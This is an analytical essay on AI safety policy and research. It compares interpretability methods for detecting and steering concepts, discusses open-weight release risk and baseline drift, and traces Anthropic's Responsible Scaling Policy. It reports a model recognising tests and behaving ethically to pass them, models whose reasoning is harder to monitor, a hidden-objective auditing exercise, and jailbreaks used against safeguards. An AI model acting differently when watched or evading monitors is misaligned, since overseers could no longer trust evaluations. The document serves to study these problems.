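The difference in means is one of the simplest internal methods. Researchers average the activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and use the result as a direction. This method beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks, but asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either.

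Bad labels caused part of the autoencoders' poor performance. When the team used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, instead of relying on the published labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That only matched the score of a program that counts words, and steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a tool that can detect a concept may not be useful for controlling it.

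In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the benchmark had been unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features with their own method, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA. This suggests that the low scores Wu and colleagues found for autoencoders were partly due to poor labels. However, LoRA did much worse than prompting in the original test, and the new method relies on supervision, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

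### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had published the ones that both other groups tested on Gemma. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the team's own test in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

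An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.99 on the unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but contrary to the team's prediction, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations $\hat{h}$ instead of the original activations $h$. This lowered the probe's score on the unfamiliar examples by 0.048, so the autoencoder had discarded some information useful for detecting harmful intent. That can happen because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately overall, without giving special weight to that information.

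The autoencoder did help find a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this clue before the final comparison. Removing it also made the ordinary probe more reliable, so the published scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to find similar faults in their own datasets, but then showed that they could have found them by looking at the texts an ordinary probe scored highest.

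DeepMind's team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after this. Smith and colleagues stress that they did not decide this because of any single failure, since any one task might suit autoencoders badly. They were more worried that it was so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simpler methods, which they would not expect if autoencoders were a great advance.

The decision doesn't look like the nirvana fallacy, because the team compared autoencoders with existing probes that used fewer resources and worked better. The team also kept autoencoders for exploring strange behaviour, where a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for and so can't train a probe.

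### Replacing a method or adding a check

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he had given up that view by 2025. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much. Researchers may find signs of deception, but finding none proves little, because they may not have understood the relevant part of the network. A capable model might even learn to arrange its internal activity in ways that a particular tool can't read.

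Nanda's criticism of the case for relying on interpretability resembles Demsetz's criticism of "the grass is always greener" thinking. Supporters of interpretability had explained at length why a model's answers can't be trusted, then assumed that its internals would be easier to read reliably. Nanda still saw a use for interpretability, because tests of behaviour are also unreliable and interpretability can catch problems they miss.

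How many it catches depends on whether the two methods fail on the same cases. Suppose each check misses 20% of problems, and developers investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. A problem gets through only if both checks miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first did})$$

If two checks each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 10%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and together they still miss 20%.

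A tool can therefore do worse than another in every direct comparison and still be worth using alongside it. For example, if an existing check misses 20% of problems and a new one misses 40%, replacing the old check would double the misses, but using both would cut them to 8% if their errors are independent. A different new check that misses only 20% would add nothing if it misses the same problems as the existing one.

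The extra check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and those errors are independent too, the pair will flag 19,900 per million harmless conversations instead of 10,000, and someone has to review them. Nanda suggests saving money by running a cheap probe on everything and using a more expensive test, such as having another model read the written reasoning, only when the probe raises an alarm. But a problem then has to trigger both checks, so with independent errors the developers catch $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%, of problems and miss 36%. To avoid this, they would have to make the probe sensitive enough to miss very little, and accept that it will send many harmless conversations to the second test.

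None of the 2025 comparisons measured how often different methods make the same errors. Even Kantamneni and colleagues, who added autoencoders to a set of other tools, had their hypothetical researcher use only one method per task. There is some reason to expect an autoencoder and an ordinary probe to make many of the same errors, because both use the same activations and the autoencoder loses some of the information in them. Pairing a probe with a model that reads the written reasoning seems more promising, since the two use different evidence.

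Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 better illustrate what an independent check can do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Another test of the same kind would probably have failed for the same reason. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure is uncertain, because the correction was only partial and subtracting a direction can also disturb other behaviour, but without this check the company might have accepted the zero rate as accurate.

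An exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 is also encouraging. One team gave a model a hidden objective, and other teams, with different kinds of access to the model, tried to work out what was wrong with it. Amodei reports that several succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. His essay doesn't give separate results for teams with and without the tools, so it is evidence that the tools can help an investigation, but it doesn't show how much they add to other methods.

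### Two laboratories change direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, sets out what DeepMind's team would do instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues recommend giving each project a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success would indicate progress towards the real goal. One example is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the accuracy and sparsity of autoencoders, which told them little about whether autoencoders were useful.

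Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to explain completely how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving and already support some of Anthropic's monitoring. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

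One of Lindsey's reasons is that the simpler methods work less well on newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checks that read a model's reasoning will miss more as these trends continue. The 2025 comparisons therefore can't settle how useful internal methods will be for later models, even if their results are all correct.

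Some researchers think comparisons like these are unfair to interpretability. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the field does the extra work of looking inside a model and then has to compete with methods that don't. In its view, the research that survives is whatever improved a score, whether or not it improved understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's uses before inventing it, and to consider only plans that would work within ten years.

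This objection has some force against Smith and colleagues' assumption that a tool with a great future should already be useful for something. A half-finished theory may have no uses. But the objection can't protect every research programme indefinitely, or no result would ever count against one. Researchers can test a long-term claim directly, without requiring an immediate application. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder it tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they did fairly well on the usual measure, accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

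Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Comparing a method's results on a trained network with its results on a random one is a fair test even for research that won't have practical uses for decades.

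Time is also a problem for the long-term case. Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. A method that arrives after the systems it was meant to check can't help with the decision to release them. This is a good reason for a company's safety team to prefer quicker work, but a weaker one for a university group with different skills and no models to release. DeepMind's team says it can't rule out that the more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment, and it doesn't ask others to stop pursuing them.

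*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. The last layer of a well-known image network had looked too tangled to interpret, but in versions with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it also holds for language models, researchers could study the neurons directly and would have much less need for sparse autoencoders.

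## Releasing model weights and the marginal risk test

Researchers could test sparse autoencoders on Gemma because Google had published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which it could not have done if users had their own copies.

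*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes the release of weights as irreversible. A developer can stop distributing the files but can't recall existing copies, and restrictions on who may download them are hard to enforce. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, and users can train it further until its safeguards no longer work.

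The same freedom has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments, even after the company that released it stops offering it. Users can change an open model's behaviour, including what it may say, which developers of closed models decide alone. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, an advocate of open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

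These benefits have limits. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. Open models also do little to reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing power.

### The six steps of the framework

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. An analyst applies their framework to one kind of misuse at a time. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and how, and then the risk and defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The table condenses their two worked examples.

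| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers or states find flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Companies search their own software and reward outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the tools are widespread |
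| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many images and documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty | Assumes that better models will not favour attackers | Assumes that people will keep misusing models already released |

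Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. One of these had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but people could already find such information online. The incomplete studies had not shown on their own that open models made society less safe, though the missing steps did not make them wrong.

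Such conclusions can quickly become outdated. The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. The sixth step is useful here because it produces a record of which assumption to recheck.

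A developer can't decide whether to release a model from this framework alone, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of keeping the model closed, and it can't cover misuse that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also allow baselines other than the present situation, such as releasing the model through the developer's own service. Anyone who uses that baseline has to check how well the service's safeguards work, since people can sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too.

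### How the NTIA applied marginal risk

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, made marginal risk the basis of its report to President Biden, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models. The risk also had to come from future models and add to the risk from models already released.

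The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models now or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government not restrict open models for now, measure how far they trailed closed ones, and agree on thresholds for action. It considered intermediate options, such as giving vetted researchers access first or widening access in stages, but warned that restrictions would slow safety research and might drive talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing capable models, the risks would remain whatever the United States did.

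Waiting for evidence has a drawback because nobody can undo a release. The NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify keeping a model closed may appear only after its release.

The report also says that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because a new model exactly as dangerous as an existing open model adds no marginal risk by the NTIA's definition.

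### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate this by acting as the attacker.

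The team trained versions of the larger model that no longer refused harmful requests and were as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release these versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that the company asked before release. One, which applies an absolute standard, was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

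To apply the absolute standard, the team compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two had about the same average score. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered models did not reach High.

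The main open models compared with gpt-oss were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all Chinese. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, scoring about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. One exception was a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models even without the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

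The evidence for a small marginal risk seems fairly good. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The estimate of its absolute risk is less secure. The team used fairly simple tools and limited training data, and they admit that they may have underestimated what the model could do. Attackers can keep the weights and apply better methods later. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it involved outsiders.

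If gpt-oss had not been released, people could still have downloaded the three Chinese models, so the decision to release it looks reasonable. A rule that kept gpt-oss closed because it could repeat textbook biology would have denied researchers a useful tool while the same information remained available in textbooks. The framework's main strength is that it prevents this mistake, which is a version of the nirvana fallacy.

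### Ten releases that each pass the test

The framework's main weakness is that it allows baseline drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in any year is 5%, and a government allows any release that adds no more than 2 percentage points. Ten companies then release one model each, in turn, and each model adds 1 point. All ten pass, and the chance of an attack rises to 15%. With a limit of $m$ points per release, $n$ releases can add up to $nm$ points without breaking the rule.

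A single model that added all 10 points would have failed the test, so the rule also rewards splitting a release. A company whose new model would add 6 points could publish two weaker versions first, so that each of the three releases adds only 2 points.

Drift can occur even when no single release adds risk. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release will make no difference, because the other will publish anyway. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together cause the whole increase in risk.

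Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any one of them being a clear jump, and wrote that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar pattern in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Open and closed models had both improved at hacking, but the gap between them had broadly held since July, so measuring only the gap would have shown little change. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model of June 2026, on three new simulated networks.

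Total risk does not have to rise with every release, because defences can improve too. If better defences remove half a point of risk between one release and the next, the ten releases add 5.5 points instead of 10. If they remove a full point each time, the increase is only 1. The total therefore depends heavily on the pace of releases, which a limit on each release does not account for.

### Three remedies for baseline drift

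One remedy is for a regulator to compare every new model with the risk that existed on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. Under a 2-point limit, the third release in the example would then fail. The framework permits this because it does not require the baseline to be the present situation. But as time passes, the test will increasingly block models that do no harm. Once ten models are public, a university that publishes an eleventh, weaker one adds no risk, yet its model fails because of the risk the earlier ones added. The regulator can avoid this by moving the date forward, but each move accepts all the risk that has built up since the previous date.

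A cumulative cap limits the total risk that all releases add. With a cap of 5 points, the sixth release in the example would fail, while the university's harmless model would still pass. But the first five companies would use up the whole allowance, however little good their models do, so every company would have a reason to publish early. Somebody would also have to enforce the cap on companies in different countries.

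Both remedies require people to measure risk in percentage points, which nobody can do. OpenAI had only test scores. In practice, a cap would probably have to be a capability level that no open model may exceed, like OpenAI's High. The two standards did not conflict over gpt-oss, which stayed below that level and added little. They would conflict if a model crossed that level after another open model had already done so, because the marginal test would favour release and the absolute standard would forbid it. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, so developers should expect to face this choice.

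The easiest remedy is to report both the added risk and the total risk. The tenth company in the example would have to publish that its model adds 1 point and that the total has risen from 5% to 15%. This wouldn't block any release by itself, but it would stop a developer from presenting a small addition as if the total were also small. It would work better alongside thresholds agreed in advance, as the NTIA recommended, because a government that waits until the total is alarming can't take back the models that raised it. Reporting both figures would also help with company policies that let safeguards depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came to do.

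### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a general index of AI performance and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they have not released.

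Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

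These figures depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models towards public tests, which may explain part of the difference. The gap may also not always be longer in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open model GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, but only as capable overall as one from December 2025.

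Equally capable models can pose different risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a study by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it received. When an open model catches up with a closed one, people can use that level of capability, perhaps for the first time, without the closed model's refusals or its developer's monitoring.

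### Does withholding one model change anything?

Developers who publish weights often argue that keeping one model closed would change little, because similar models are available or soon will be. This is largely true for a model near or behind the best open ones. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, people could still have downloaded Ergo. By Raschka's measure, the best open model on 3 December would then have been at most 84 days further behind.

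The argument is much weaker for the leading closed models. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, everyone would gain capabilities that open models might otherwise take about three months to reach, or perhaps six months or more in cybersecurity.

The benefit of delaying attackers' access to a model by a few months depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose a new model finds flaws that lead to 20 serious break-ins a month until companies fix them, which takes six months. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, there are 120 break-ins. If defenders get it three months earlier, there are 60, and with a six-month lead there are none. But if companies start the repairs only when attackers get the model, the delay postpones the 120 break-ins without preventing any.

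This point is central to a dispute over Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. The open model GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Then, in October, a wave of critical security flaws came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

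Lambert's evidence comes from a period when defenders had several months to prepare before an open model caught up, so it cannot show what would have happened without that time. The October disclosures do not settle the question either, because defenders also find and report flaws, and fixing those flaws makes software safer.

The gap exists partly because developers hold models back. Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If every leading developer decided that withholding its own model was pointless, the gap would disappear and defenders would lose their head start.

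A company deciding whether to release a model's weights has to take other developers' releases as given, but a government can sometimes change them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban that bound only American companies would not have removed the best open model of 3 December, because that model was Chinese. It might still have delayed a release by an American company with a stronger closed model. The United States would need China's cooperation to slow the spread of these capabilities for longer.

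## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Developers who publish weights often argue that holding back alone would change little. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy was the first safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. For more than two years, many readers had taken it as a unilateral commitment to stop developing stronger models if Anthropic couldn't make them safe, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that keeping such a commitment could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would take the lead.

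### Thresholds, safeguards and an implied pause

The first version, from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, expecting to fill them in once it knew more. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 for the first time, which meant securing the model's weights more strongly and using filters to block dangerous requests and answers.

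*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an absolute standard, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop if those safeguards weren't ready in time.

But the policy had an exception for competitors, which widened over time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From version 2.0, it could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

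The table summarizes the policy's history, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was the current version as of 2 December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels and the implied pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes tests and safeguards less specific; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; widens the exception for competitors |
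| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
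| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; guarantees full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Detailed rules proved hard to follow exactly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several small breaches, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.2 is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied it. The company explained that the biological danger it was concerned about required many people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft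 by an employee. That may be right, but when a company loosens a standard just as it starts to matter, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

### The 2023 dispute over voluntary policies

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main aim. METR's first post on the subject suggested an exception for cases where other developers rushed ahead. A company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

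Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher, defended the policies that October. He thought a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause would reduce risk further but would be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option. He expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would otherwise have had serious reservations about them. Karnofsky argued that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was might still agree to pause under certain conditions.

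Simeon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI thought the policies fell well short of ordinary risk management in other dangerous industries. They set no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so nobody could check whether the safeguards were sufficient. He also feared that a phrase like "responsible scaling" might convince governments that companies had the problem under control, and make stricter rules harder to pass.

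Later events partly supported both sides. By early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, which had also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Christiano and Karnofsky were therefore right that voluntary policies could lead to regulation. But the laws mostly just made publishing a framework mandatory, and Karnofsky concedes that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

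In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money had gone into this conditional approach, and called it a huge waste. Other commenters thought that figure was too high. Karnofsky replied that campaigns for an immediate slowdown had achieved even less. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same people had spent those years asking for direct limits, so it remains unclear which plan was better.

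### What Anthropic promised in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explained that the company had previously promised to keep its own risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now thought that pausing while others continued could backfire, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

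The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. At that point Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither users backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to protect weights from theft by states. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations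 but does not commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the change affects the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

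Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but says it will grade itself on them and try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to cover some models it uses only internally, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

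If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are dangerous too, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this argument played a major part in the decision. The company also has to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its marginal contribution is small, which makes baseline drift harder to hide. But a complete outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions.

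Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
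| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a careless competitor close behind, although Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the new policy. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Since version 3.1, the appendix has included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders would have difficulty showing that Anthropic had not seriously considered a pause.

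### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He had joined Anthropic full-time the month before, with the policy as his main job. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, so he had a large financial interest in the company's success. That interest is relevant to his claims about what would harm the company too much, though it doesn't make his argument wrong, and he was unusually well placed to see how the old policy worked.

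His central argument concerns a grey zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. The old policy relied on companies finding a line between the two that came early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for a warning to persuade governments. Anthropic could not find such a line for biological weapons. It applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but more than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

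Karnofsky expects companies to stay in this grey zone for a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused there on its own, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He argues that some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks a company winning a race is in a better position to propose a truce.

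The old policy also put pressure on Anthropic staff's judgements about thresholds. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable and safeguards further along. He doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the stakes rose.

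His third complaint was that the goals for the higher levels were out of reach. The ASL-3 goal of making models hard to jailbreak had been difficult but achievable, and it led many teams to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The higher levels seemed to require protecting the weights from the world's best-equipped states, perhaps within two years. RAND had concluded that its highest security level, SL5, was not currently possible. Faced with such a goal, staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his personal record than the world record.

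He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". Burdensome rules with little benefit lead staff to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, and may turn people against safety measures in general. He also preferred to revise the policy early, because a last-minute revision would have taught other companies that they could drop a promise once it became inconvenient. He still thinks it might someday be right for a company to pause alone, but he doubts that anyone can define the conditions well enough in advance to promise it.

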